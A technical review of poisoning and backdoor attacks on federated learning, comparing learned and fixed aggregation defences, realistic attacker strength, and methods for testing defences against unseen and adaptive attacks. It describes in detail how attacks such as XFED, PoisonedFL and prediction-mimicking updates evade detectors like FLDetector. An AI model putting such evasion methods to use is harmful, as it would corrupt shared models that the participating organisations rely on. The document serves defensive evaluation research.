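Li and colleagues prove that pre-training reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, a point where neither the server nor any simulated attacker can gain much by slightly changing its policy. Reaching a tolerance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations and 1/ε⁴ simulated training runs per estimate. For ε = 0.1, that is about 100 iterations and 10,000 runs per estimate, ignoring constants. The experiments used 100 iterations but only one run per sampled attack, with a simplified algorithm that the theorem does not cover.

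The theorem concerns the simulated game, so it does not guarantee that the real model will be accurate or that the policy will adapt to the real attacker. It also assumes that the server loses in proportion to what the attacker gains, which suits an attacker who wants low accuracy. Pan and colleagues state that this assumption holds for backdoors too, but it does not hold under the rewards Li and colleagues define. If two models are equally accurate on ordinary inputs and only one has a backdoor, the server's reward is the same for both, but the attacker prefers the one with the backdoor.

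### Results on mixed attacks

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and a version of the defence pre-trained only on fixed attacks, in which the attackers do not learn. The table gives the model's accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate. "Clipped median" shortens updates and then takes their median. Li and colleagues tuned its clipping strength and the strength of NeuroClip by hand.

| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust and NeuroClip | Clipped median | Learned defence |
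|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 11% | 71% / 11% | 53% / 12% | 71% / 10% |
| Inner product manipulation | 68% / 11% | 67% / 10% | 52% / 12% | 69% / 6% |
| Attack by Fang and colleagues | 71% / 10% | 71% / 10% | 51% / 12% | 71% / 4% |
| Fixed patch | 71% / 100% | 71% / 11% | 52% / 53% | 71% / 1% |
| Split patch | 70% / 80% | 66% / 99% | 49% / 63% | 67% / 28% |
| Inner product manipulation and fixed patch | 69% / 100% | 68% / 3% | 51% / 58% | 69% / 0% |
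| Fang attack and split patch | 70% / 76% | 60% / 84% | 48% / 63% | 69% / 21% |

Pre-training included all four single attacks, so only the two combinations were new to the server. Against attacks on accuracy, the learned defence was at most about a point more accurate than the best fixed defence. Against the fixed patch, FLTrust with NeuroClip already kept the backdoor's success rate at 11%, the same as without any attack. The learned defence had a large advantage only against the split patch, with or without the second attack. Li and colleagues used the same random seeds for every defence and do not report how much results vary between runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

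The split patch also shows why fixed settings work poorly. When Li and colleagues tightened the norm-clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.05, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 44%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 36%. Adding NeuroClip to FLTrust made the split patch more successful, which gives some support to Xu and Shu's claim that defences can be incompatible.

### Attacks left out of pre-training

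Pan and colleagues call an attack uncertain if pre-training included it but the server does not know that it is the one under way, and unknown if pre-training did not include it. Most attacks in the table are uncertain, and two other comparisons give better evidence on unknown attacks.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues pre-trained the server on fixed attacks and then exposed it to a learned attack on accuracy. The server adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. In the other, they pre-trained a server on learned attacks and then exposed it to the attack by Fang and colleagues, which was not part of its pre-training. It did only slightly worse than a server pre-trained on both kinds of attack. Pre-training therefore helped against a new attack that was weaker than the simulated ones, but did little against a stronger one.

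Another test used two unseen attacks on MNIST. The server reached 86.9% accuracy against a version of the Fang attack that can see honest updates and 87.2% against a learned attacker restricted to one number per round, compared with 86.5% against the learned attacker from pre-training. Li and colleagues remark on the better results against unseen attacks, but the result for the restricted attacker is unsurprising because it can do only part of what the original attacker could.

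The tests against learned attackers also favour the adaptive defence. Li and colleagues trained the attackers before the first round. Those facing Krum or NeuroClip trained against the defence actually in use, while those facing the adaptive defence trained against its starting policy, which the server then changed. In the game itself, the attacker responds to the adjusted policy.

The defence was weaker when the server did not know the backdoor's trigger. On CIFAR-10, a server that knew the trigger and the target label, and had real client data, removed a learned backdoor almost completely. When it knew the label but not the trigger, the backdoor still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Reverse engineering the trigger during training cut the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. On MNIST, a server pre-trained on learned attackers reduced the success rate of an ordinary fixed-patch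 backdoor to 0.9%. It had not trained against that attack, but its pre-training had used pieces of the same patch.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for how much performance can change with an unseen attack. For a fixed starting policy, the gap between the reward against the new attack and the average reward against the m simulated attacks is at most

(2ηG²/m) · Σ D(new, i) + R · D(new, average).

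G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training runs under two attacks, leaving out the server's own choices. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two attacks. It ranges from 0 for identical attacks to 1 for attacks that never produce the same run.

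This distance easily reaches or approaches 1. Suppose that in each round a new attack has a 5% chance of sending an update that no simulated attack would send. Over 200 rounds, the chance that it never does so is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the distance is at least 0.99996. The second term alone then allows almost any reward. Two attacks that follow slightly different formulas, such as shifts of 0.34 and 0.35 standard deviations, can also be at distance 1 even though they do nearly the same harm. The formula correctly implies that similar attacks give similar results, but an operator cannot use it to judge whether a particular attack is similar enough. Nobody has measured how similar is enough, for example by moving an attack step by step away from the simulated ones until adaptation fails.

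The server pre-trained on simulations with 5% to 50% malicious clients, and the tests used 20%, 30% or 40%, all within that range. The 2023 technical report explicitly assumes that the server knows upper limits on the share of malicious clients and on how much clients' data differ. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a subset of the possible unknowns, and that preparing for a wide range of attacks would make pre-training slow.

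### When the simulator does not match the clients

The simulated federation is too different from the real one for its policy to work without adaptation, but the policy is a useful starting point. Under inner product manipulation on CIFAR-10, the pre-trained policy without adaptation reached an average accuracy of 12.8%, slightly below the 13.7% of plain averaging. Adaptation from a random starting policy reached 37.6%, and pre-training followed by adaptation reached 68.6%.

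Li and colleagues measured the effect of poor data at the server on MNIST, again under inner product manipulation. Accuracy was 89.5% with 100 images drawn at random from all the clients' data and 85.5% with 60. With 20 images it was 69.0%, because two of the ten digits were missing. Skewing the 100 images so that 70% came from one class reduced accuracy to 75.7%. These tests do not cover a server whose data come from a different source altogether, such as one that holds only adults' scans while the hospitals in its network also train on children's.

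### When the feedback is misleading

An attacker who understands the adaptation stage could have malicious clients behave honestly until it ends, which is after the first 100 rounds on CIFAR-10. The server would then tune its policy to a federation without attackers and stop updating it before the attack began. The policy would still choose new settings as the model changed, but it would not learn from the attack. Malicious updates could also distort the images that the server reconstructs to estimate its reward. Li and colleagues tested neither possibility.

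*FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) studies misleading signals in a simpler system. In each round, the server chooses between plain averaging, the median and Krum, based on how much the lengths of the updates vary, how closely their directions agree, and the length of their average. A rule's reward is the change in accuracy on the server's own validation data, minus a penalty for rules that need more computation. The server uses past rounds to estimate each rule's reward in the current conditions, and adds a bonus for rules it has tried less.

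One of Haque and colleagues' attackers gives its updates the average length of honest updates, which hides it from the first measurement. They report that the server still learned better choices than any fixed rule. The attack distorts the measurements but not the reward, which comes from validation data that clients cannot alter. However, the reward depends only on ordinary accuracy, so a good backdoor would not reduce it.

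Attackers can still influence the reward through their timing. Suppose the server chooses between rules by averaging each one's past rewards. Without an attack, plain averaging earns 0.1 points per round and the median earns 0.05 because it takes more computation. If the attackers wait for 50 rounds and then make plain averaging lose 0.5 points per round, the server needs five bad rounds before the median has the higher average. If they wait for 500 rounds, it needs 46 bad rounds, and the model loses 23 points of accuracy. The server in *FedStrategist* might react sooner if its measurements changed when the attack began, but an attacker who imitates honest updates would try to prevent that.

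### The trust-aware Q-network

Vedant Palit's *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* uses reinforcement learning to adjust each client's trust score, which determines the client's weight in the aggregate. In every round, the server checks the direction of the client's contribution, how far its length is from the median, and how it changes accuracy on a small validation set. The server uses these signals to update its estimate of how likely the client is to be malicious. It then raises, lowers or keeps the trust score based on the output of a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action.

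The score changes by the formula

new trust = old trust · (1 − 0.3A + 0.2C),

where A measures how abnormal the client looks and C how much it contributes. A client with A = 1 and C = 0 falls to 70% of its previous trust each time, and to about 17% after five rounds. The server's motive for relying on indirect signals is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from it. But the server could not compute these signals for each client without seeing what that client sent.

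The reward is also hard to obtain in practice. It combines validation accuracy, the backdoor's success rate, and whether the server penalised the right clients. An operator knows the last two only in a simulation, where the attackers and the trigger are chosen in advance. A trained network could run without the reward, but it could not keep learning from it during a real attack.

Palit tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of them taking part in each round, and 20% malicious. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose to 62.3%, but the backdoor's success rate also rose, from 1.1% in the first round to 20.4% in the tenth and 42.9% in the last. The defence's ability to rank malicious clients above honest ones fell from 0.73 to 0.50, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One reason may be that the simulation picks the malicious clients again each round, which undermines any score built up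 over time.

Palit's experiments do not include any fixed aggregation rules, although Palit writes that the defence substantially outperforms them. They compare the defence with three other ways of controlling the trust scores, one of them random. All three left the model at about 16% accuracy, so outperforming them is weak evidence for the defence. Their low accuracy may be because the published formula does not divide by the total trust, so lowering everyone's trust shrinks the whole model.

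Removing signals made little difference. The backdoor succeeded 42.8% of the time with all three signals and 47.0% with direction alone, a gap similar to the four-to-six-point variation between runs. Differences between clients' data mattered more, and the backdoor succeeded 61.1% of the time with the most uneven split.

All the reported results concern one kind of backdoor, a small patch with a fixed target label. Palit's settings include options for sign flipping and colluding attackers, but the paper reports no results for either and no tests on attacks that the network had not trained against.

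## How much power to grant an unknown attacker

An operator who cannot predict the attack still has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for. Preparing for an unlimited attacker is impossible, because no rule that relies on the updates alone can work once half the clients are malicious. Researchers disagree about what share of the clients an attacker can realistically control, and about whether it can see honest updates, know the defence and coordinate its clients. In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker controlled 10% to 50% of the clients, and in many it could see every honest update.

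### What it costs to control many clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued against assuming such strong attackers in 2021. To send false updates, an attacker must take over the software on each device. It could buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, rent a network of infected devices, or build one by exploiting a popular app. At $25 a phone, a quarter of Gboard's billion installations would cost over $6 billion, and 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed, and those engineers could make money more directly from stolen logins or ransomware. Someone at the app's maker might reach a double-digit share of the clients, but would probably control the server as well.

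On this basis, and after discussions with practitioners, Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed practical limits of 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Their attacker is otherwise strong. It knows the aggregation rule, and the clients it controls share data and updates.

When up to 1% of clients were malicious, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm clipping mostly lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than five points. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that operators of large networks do not need computationally demanding rules.

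Their results for plain averaging are weaker evidence. They give two figures for the accuracy lost on FEMNIST with 0.01% of clients malicious, ten points in the introduction and about two in the detailed results. They also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a factor such as 10²⁰, and they say one such update ruins the model. If an attacker turns up once in 200 rounds, the highest accuracy may be the accuracy before it first turned up. An operator who deployed the final model could get much lower accuracy.

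### The Stack Overflow experiment

Khan and colleagues tested plain averaging on a larger federation by training a small language model on Stack Overflow posts, with each of 342,477 users as a client. The server sampled 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues did serious damage, but Khan and colleagues consider that share impractical because with about 300,000 clients it means taking over 60,000 devices. They report that plain averaging was unaffected with less than 5% malicious, although in the same passage they put the limit at 2%.

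Sampling does not explain this result, because at 5% a round of 50 contains 2.5 malicious clients on average, and 92% of rounds contain at least one. In principle, a single client can move a plain average anywhere, so the result must depend on how large the false updates were. The server also passed the average to Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the size of recent updates, which limits how far one huge update can move the model. The experiment therefore shows that a particular attack fails at small shares, not that plain averaging is safe below 5%.

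### Federated learning in practice

Operators seem to agree that the danger is small, or at least they rarely install defences. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 14 federated learning platforms offer a robust aggregation rule. All three offer Krum, and two also offer Bulyan. The paper blames this scarcity partly on unrealistic research, and argues that researchers should assume attackers who control 1% to 10% of clients, take part only when the server happens to sample them, and cannot see honest updates. An attacker who waited for every honest update before computing its own might miss the deadline, because it would have to wait for the slowest client.

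Chen and colleagues support this with two calculations for a server that samples 10 of 100 clients. They find that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. (The exact figure is 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round.) But few of the attacks described so far need four clients out of ten. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this assumes the attacker controls only one client. An attacker with ten clients has at least one picked in 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

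In simulations of backdoors without any defence, attacks that worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became much less reliable under practical ones. On hospital discharge records, only the edge-case backdoor stayed consistently effective. On shopping records, the split patch succeeded at one particular share of attackers, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed there, which would have alerted an operator. On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several backdoors still succeeded often.

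These results give little evidence of how much the attacker's share of clients matters. Chen and colleagues define their ideal and practical settings to differ only in how much clients' data, devices and connections vary. Their simulations had only 100 clients, so the smallest share they tested, 1%, was a single client that the server sampled about once every ten rounds. Their software includes attacks on accuracy, but they have not published results for them.

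### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough. They agree that controlling thousands of devices through a central command server is impractical, but argue that an attacker could instead release malware that acts on its own on every phone it infects.

In their attack, XFED, each malicious client first trains honestly and then computes

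false model = w − μ · w/‖w‖,

where w is the client's honestly trained model. The client sets μ by looking at how the global model changed over the last eight rounds. For each parameter it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and μ is the length of the resulting vector. According to the formula, the push shrinks every parameter towards zero. The malicious clients all start the round from the same global model, so they push in nearly the same direction without exchanging anything.

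The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20% of clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was 93% to 95% on MNIST and 72% to 75% on Purchase, a set of shopping records. Of the three defences not yet described, clipped clustering shortens long updates, splits the updates into two clusters and averages the larger one. SignGuard groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries, and FreqFed looks for unusual frequency patterns in them.

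| Defence | MNIST, all 100 clients each round | Purchase, all 100 clients each round | Purchase, 100 of 10,000 clients each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
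| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 56.0 | 10.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

Clipped clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed lost about as much accuracy as plain averaging, so they probably let most of the false updates through. FLTrust held up best, but the server's clean data has to resemble the clients' data. When Mouri and colleagues drew 70% of the server's examples from a single class instead of 10%, accuracy on Purchase without an attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%, and the loss under attack rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points.

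Smaller shares of malicious clients also did damage. On MNIST, 5% was enough to defeat clipped clustering, SignGuard, FoolsGold, FLAME and FreqFed. In the Purchase test with 10,000 clients, SignGuard lost 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and 73 points when 20% were.

These attackers are weak in only some ways. Malware that needs no command server still has to infect as many phones as malware that uses one. XFED also assumes that every client receives the global model in every round. In the test with 10,000 clients, the server samples a given client only about once in 100 rounds, so a real phone would not see eight consecutive changes. Infected phones could fill the gaps by pooling their observations, but XFED rules that out. Mouri and colleagues tested no share of compromised clients below 1%, so they did not cover the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

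### How many attackers are in a round

If a share p of a large population is malicious and the server samples 50 clients at random, the chance of drawing exactly k malicious ones is

C(50, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of 50. A majority means at least 26.

| Malicious share | Expected number in the round | Chance of at least one | Chance of a majority |
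|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | About 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | About 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 20% | 10 | Over 99.99% | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even when 20% of clients are malicious, they form a majority in only about one round in two million. But if the server samples only ten clients, at least six of them are malicious in 0.6% of rounds, or about three times in a run of 500.

With 50 clients per round, the greater danger is that more attackers turn up than the operator has allowed for. If 20% of all clients are malicious, an operator might allow for ten per round, the expected number, but more than ten turn up in 42% of rounds. Bulyan can allow for at most 11 out of 50, and more than 11 turn up in 29% of rounds. To keep such rounds below one in a thousand, the operator must allow for 19. This variation between rounds may partly explain why Multi-Krum lost 40 points on Purchase with random sampling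 but only 17.5 when the same 100 clients took part in every round.

### Why the two sides can both be right

The two sides tested different proportions of malicious clients. When 0.1% of clients are malicious, 95% of rounds that sample 50 clients include no attacker, and norm clipping limits the damage in the rest. When 20% are malicious, practically every round includes an attacker, so the same push can be repeated until its effect accumulates.

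Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how well honest clients agree. Suppose the server shortens every update to the same length, and the malicious clients all push against the honest average. If the honest average is a times as long as a single honest update, a malicious share s reverses the training step when s > (1 − s) · a, which means

s > a/(1 + a).

If honest clients agree perfectly, a is 1 and the attackers need half the clients. If a is 0.25 they need 20%, and if a is 0.05 they need about 5%. Whether 5% is enough to do serious damage therefore depends on the task. Honest clients also tend to agree less as training converges, so the attackers may need a smaller share late in a run. But 0.1% would be enough only if the honest updates almost cancelled one another.

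The attacker's goal matters as much as the share of clients it controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on accuracy, but a backdoor attack such as Neurotoxin needs very few false updates.

### Seeing honest updates, coordinating and knowing the defence

In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) distinguish blind attackers, who change their own updates without considering anyone else's, from informed ones. They argue that informed attacks such as *A Little Is Enough* and Min-Max require the attacker to see the whole round. Their design has no central server, and small committees of clients check one another's updates, so no participant sees the whole round.

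Hiding the honest clients' updates from the attacker helps less than it seems, because the attacker can estimate their average from its own clients' data. In the earlier example with 12 malicious clients out of 50 and a million parameters, that estimate would be off by about 0.29σ per entry, which is a distance of 289σ over the whole update. If the attacker adds the 336σ shift at right angles to this error, the false update is about 443σ from the honest mean. A typical honest update is much farther away, at 1,000σ. The estimate is worse if the attacker's clients have unusual data, or if it controls only one or two.

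*FLAegis* (2025) assumes an attacker with this intermediate level of power. Malicious clients can coordinate and may see one another's updates, but not those of honest clients. That is a sensible default for a system where only the server collects updates. An operator gains little by assuming that malicious clients cannot coordinate, since XFED's clients did great damage without exchanging any messages.

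Operators should also assume that the attacker knows the defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues let their attacker know the exact clipping limit, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Learning how a defence works can take an attacker far less effort than controlling thousands of phones, and the PoisonedFL attack did not require that knowledge.

### Choosing a limit

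For a large network of phones, it is reasonable to limit the attacker's share of clients to 0.1% only if the operator can verify that each client is a genuine device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators already block fake accounts, but PoisonedFL relies on fake clients. An operator without such checks cannot infer the attacker's share from the price of phones. If the checks are in place, norm clipping is a reasonable defence against attacks on accuracy, but backdoors need a separate one. Malware that spreads through a popular app could still push the share to several per cent, and Chen and colleagues' range of 1% to 10% suits that case better.

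Even an attack that slightly lowers accuracy can matter at this scale. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because they have no unpoisoned model to compare it with.

In a small federation, one compromised client is already a large share, such as 20% of five hospitals, and a single dishonest employee could be enough to compromise it. Mouri and colleagues call breaching several secure networks extremely difficult, yet their main experiments would require an attacker to break into about a fifth of the participating organisations, up to 20 of them in the tests with 100 clients. Five hospitals can use Krum to allow for one malicious client if their updates agree closely enough, but Bulyan would need at least seven hospitals to do the same.

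## How to test a defence against attacks it was not designed for

Once an operator has assumed a limit on the attacker's power, it has to find a defence that holds within that limit. Published tests are an unreliable guide because many use easy data and weak attacks.

### Six pitfalls in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and found six recurring pitfalls in the experiments. The table gives the share of papers with each pitfall and an example of how much it can matter. Unless otherwise noted, the defence is the trimmed mean, and 20% of clients are malicious and use the attack by Fang and colleagues.

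| Pitfall | How common | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | About 30% used only MNIST | The attack cost two points or less on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data on every client | About half | On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 80% with mildly uneven data and 59% with very uneven data |
| Slow training method | About 40% used FedSGD | On MNIST, the attack cost 15 points with FedSGD and two with FedAvg |
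| Small federations only | About three quarters | On Stack Overflow posts, with over 300,000 clients, small malicious shares did no harm even to plain averaging |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | On Fashion-MNIST, a stronger attack left 51% accuracy instead of 59% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | On FEMNIST, most clients fared worse than the overall accuracy of 66% |

The MNIST figure looks too high. Of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues list, only six or seven used MNIST alone, although about 35 used it for some of their tests.

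On an easy dataset, the model might have survived the attack without the defence, so the tester cannot tell whether the defence worked. The tester can check by also running every attack against plain averaging. If the model survives with plain averaging too, the result is not evidence for the defence.

Some pitfalls make a defence look weaker, or an attack more dangerous, than it is. FedSGD needs many more rounds than FedAvg, which gives attackers more time, so a test with FedSGD can make a sound defence look weak. A small simulation in which a fifth of the clients are malicious can exaggerate the danger to a large network of phones. Chen and colleagues argue that research on poisoning has overstated the risk in this way. A tester therefore has to check both whether a defence stops an attack and whether anybody could carry out that attack.

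### The trimmed mean on uneven data

In one retest, Khan and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST very unevenly among 100 clients and made 20 of them malicious. The trimmed mean defence reached 86% accuracy without an attack, 59% under the attack by Fang and colleagues, and 51% under one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The second attack is stronger partly because the attackers adapt the direction of their perturbation to the honest updates in every round. Testing only the attack by Fang and colleagues would have overstated the defence's accuracy under attack by eight percentage points.

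The method of simulating uneven data made a bigger difference. Fang and colleagues sort clients into as many groups as there are classes and give each group extra images of one class. Clients in the same group have nearly identical data, and all clients have about the same number of images. The other common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. Some clients end up with only a few classes, and some with far more images than others. Khan and colleagues found this closer to real federated data.

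The attack by Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy from 84% to 75% when the data was split by groups, and from 86% to 59% when it was split by Dirichlet proportions, each at the most uneven setting tested. Papers describe both kinds of data as non-IID, so readers can tell little from that label about how hard a test was.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from nine of the ten classes and repeated the attack. Overall accuracy under attack was 48%, compared with 43% on the balanced data, but the average accuracy per class was only 27%. The overall figure was higher because the common class survived the attack fairly well and made up most of the data.

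### How FLDetector works

*FLDetector* (2022) proposes to find malicious clients by checking whether each client's updates change as they would in honest training. It is meant to handle more malicious clients than robust aggregation rules can. PoisonedFL defeats it, and Khan and colleagues designed another attack on it.

When the global model moves, an honest client's gradient changes by an amount that depends on how steeply the error curves. The server therefore predicts each client's next update as

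predicted uᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t − 1) + H · (θ(t) − θ(t − 1)),

where H approximates the Hessian, the table of the error's second derivatives. The server estimates its effect from recent changes in the model and the updates, using a standard algorithm called L-BFGS. A client's suspicion score is the distance between its actual and predicted updates over the last several rounds. If the scores fall into more than one group, the server splits the clients in two, removes those with the higher average score and restarts training.

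Suppose the model has one parameter and a client's error is (θ − 1)². Its gradient is 2(θ − 1), and H is 2. When θ moves from 0 to 0.5, the honest gradient changes from −2 to −1. The server predicts −2 + 2 × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. A client that reverses its gradient sends 2 and then 1. The server predicts 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the client's second gradient is off by 2 and looks suspicious.

The theorem in *FLDetector* covers a case close to this one, in which attackers reverse their updates and clients' data are similar. But an attacker that sends 5 in both rounds misses its predicted value of 6 by only 1, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the model settles. Honest clients keep missing their predicted values slightly, because each gradient comes from a random sample of data. An attacker that never changes its update can therefore look more consistent than an honest client. This weakness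 helps explain why FLDetector classified every PoisonedFL client as honest.

### Two retests of FLDetector

Khan and colleagues first made the tasks slightly harder by adding noise to the images or the labels. FLDetector still found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without removing an honest one. On FEMNIST it removed no clients, so it missed every malicious one.

One explanation offered for the failure is that the writers in FEMNIST differ more from one another, which leaves more room for a false update. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the tests in *FLDetector* missed no malicious client on the same dataset. The added noise or some other difference in set-up may have mattered. The method can also switch abruptly from success to failure, because the server removes clients only if it finds more than one group of scores.

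In the other retest, the attackers knew the defence. Each malicious client made the same prediction as the server and sent that prediction plus a harmful vector P. The length of P was the average distance between clients' predicted and actual updates, so the malicious updates differed from the server's predictions by a typical amount. Each prediction starts from the client's previous update, which already contains P. If P points the same way each time, the false part of the update can grow to about 50 times P over 50 rounds, while the update in each round differs from the server's prediction by only P.

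The table gives the results with 20% of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients removed, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients removed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

FLDetector sometimes increased the attackers' share of the clients. On MNIST with FedSGD, it would remove 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, it caught most of the attackers but removed so many honest clients that the attackers' share fell only to about 16%.

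Khan and colleagues measured the attack by these detection errors, not by how much it reduced accuracy, so the retest does not show how much harm the undetected updates did. It does refute the claim that the check reliably separates malicious clients from honest ones.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a new coordinated attack and a defence against it. In this defence, the server again predicts each client's update with L-BFGS, then scores the differences between predicted and actual updates over a window of rounds. Stopping that attack would not establish that the defence also stops PoisonedFL or attackers who add a typical prediction error.

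### Choosing attacks that break different assumptions

A tester can start by listing what a defence assumes and then, for each assumption, pick at least one attack that violates it. The table does this for assumptions that the defences described so far make.

| Assumption | Attack that violates it |
|---|---|
| False updates lie far from honest ones | *A Little Is Enough*, Min-Max |
| A small error in the aggregate is harmless | Inner product manipulation |
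| Attackers behave inconsistently over time | PoisonedFL |
| Malicious clients resemble one another | Independent random noise, or a single attacker |
| A typical client represents the others | Mimic |
| Damage lowers ordinary accuracy | Edge-case backdoors, Neurotoxin |
| Attackers are active from the start | Clients that train honestly at first and attack later |

Simple attacks belong in the set too. Abed and colleagues point out that random noise and sign flipping complement each other. Noise makes an update longer, while sign flipping reverses its direction without changing its length, so no single statistic detects both. For example, a server that checks only length will accept the reversed update.

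Attacks can also occur together, so a tester should include at least one run in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others try to lower accuracy. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) aims to detect both targeted and untargeted attacks during training, without knowing the attacker's strategy beforehand.

### Tuning each attack to the setting

Testing a defence against an attack of the wrong strength makes the defence look better than it is. Krum, for example, withstood inner product manipulation at its highest strength but failed at the lower ones, so a tester who had tried only the highest would have concluded that Krum was safe.

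*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image classifiers and similar models, warns against running existing attacks with their default settings. Researchers chose those settings for older defences, so the attacks may work poorly against a new defence even if it is no more robust than the old ones.

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides software that does some of this tuning. For *A Little Is Enough* and inner product manipulation, it tries a range of attack strengths on the current honest updates and keeps the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average.

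Choosing an attack's strength by the distance it produces in one round is better than using a fixed strength, but that distance is a poor measure of harm because it ignores the error's direction and its build-up over many rounds. It is safer to compare strengths over complete training runs and keep the one that leaves the lowest accuracy or, for a backdoor, the highest attack success rate.

Testing every combination of settings takes many training runs. The sample configuration in *ByzFL* has two defences, two attacks, four numbers of malicious clients, three levels of heterogeneity and three random seeds, which makes 144 runs. Trying ten strengths of each attack would raise that to 1,440. A tester can save time by searching with one seed and a few settings, then running every combination only for the strongest versions of each attack.

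### Holding out whole families of attack

Most defences have settings, such as a clipping limit or the number of clients to discard. If the designers choose these settings by looking at results against certain attacks, the results against those attacks no longer indicate how the defence handles an unknown one. Xu and Shu did this when they chose the threshold of their version of Krum by its accuracy in their own experiments. The remedy is to keep some attacks out of the tuning:

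1. Sort the attacks into families by how they get past a defence.
2. Set one family aside, and choose the defence's settings using the other families and runs without an attack.
3. Fix the settings, then tune the attacks in the missing family against them and record the results.
4. Repeat this with each family in turn, and report the results for the families that played no part in the tuning.

Testing norm clipping against a second attack can change which clipping limit looks best. Suppose the server averages 30 updates, and a backdoor requires moving the model by a distance of 2. An attacker who wants to do this in one round must send an update of length 60. Any clipping limit from 1 to 10 stops this attack, so an operator who tunes against it alone will choose 10, which shortens the fewest honest updates. An attacker who spreads the work over many rounds can then move the model by a third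 of a unit each time and reach the target in six rounds, if honest training does not undo the progress. With a limit of 1, the attacker would need 60 rounds.

Tests should hold out each family of attacks in turn, rather than individual attacks. Min-Max and Min-Sum, for example, differ only in how they measure the distance to honest updates, so a defence tuned on one is effectively tuned on the other. The strongest family should be held out too, because the defence by Li and colleagues handled an unseen attack that was weaker than those it had trained on, but not a stronger one.

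If the designers change the defence after seeing its results on the held-out attack family, that family has become part of the tuning, and they need to test it on another family they have not used.

### Attacking the defence itself

Existing attacks, however varied, were not designed for the defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data that it did not see in training.

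The basic method is to turn the server's check into a constraint on the attacker. If c(ũ) is the suspicion score of a false update ũ, and the server rejects scores above τ, the attacker looks for the update that does

the most harm to the global model, subject to c(ũ) ≤ τ.

In the attack on FLDetector, c is the distance from the prediction. Against norm clipping, it is the length of the update. If a defence has several checks, the same false update must pass every check.

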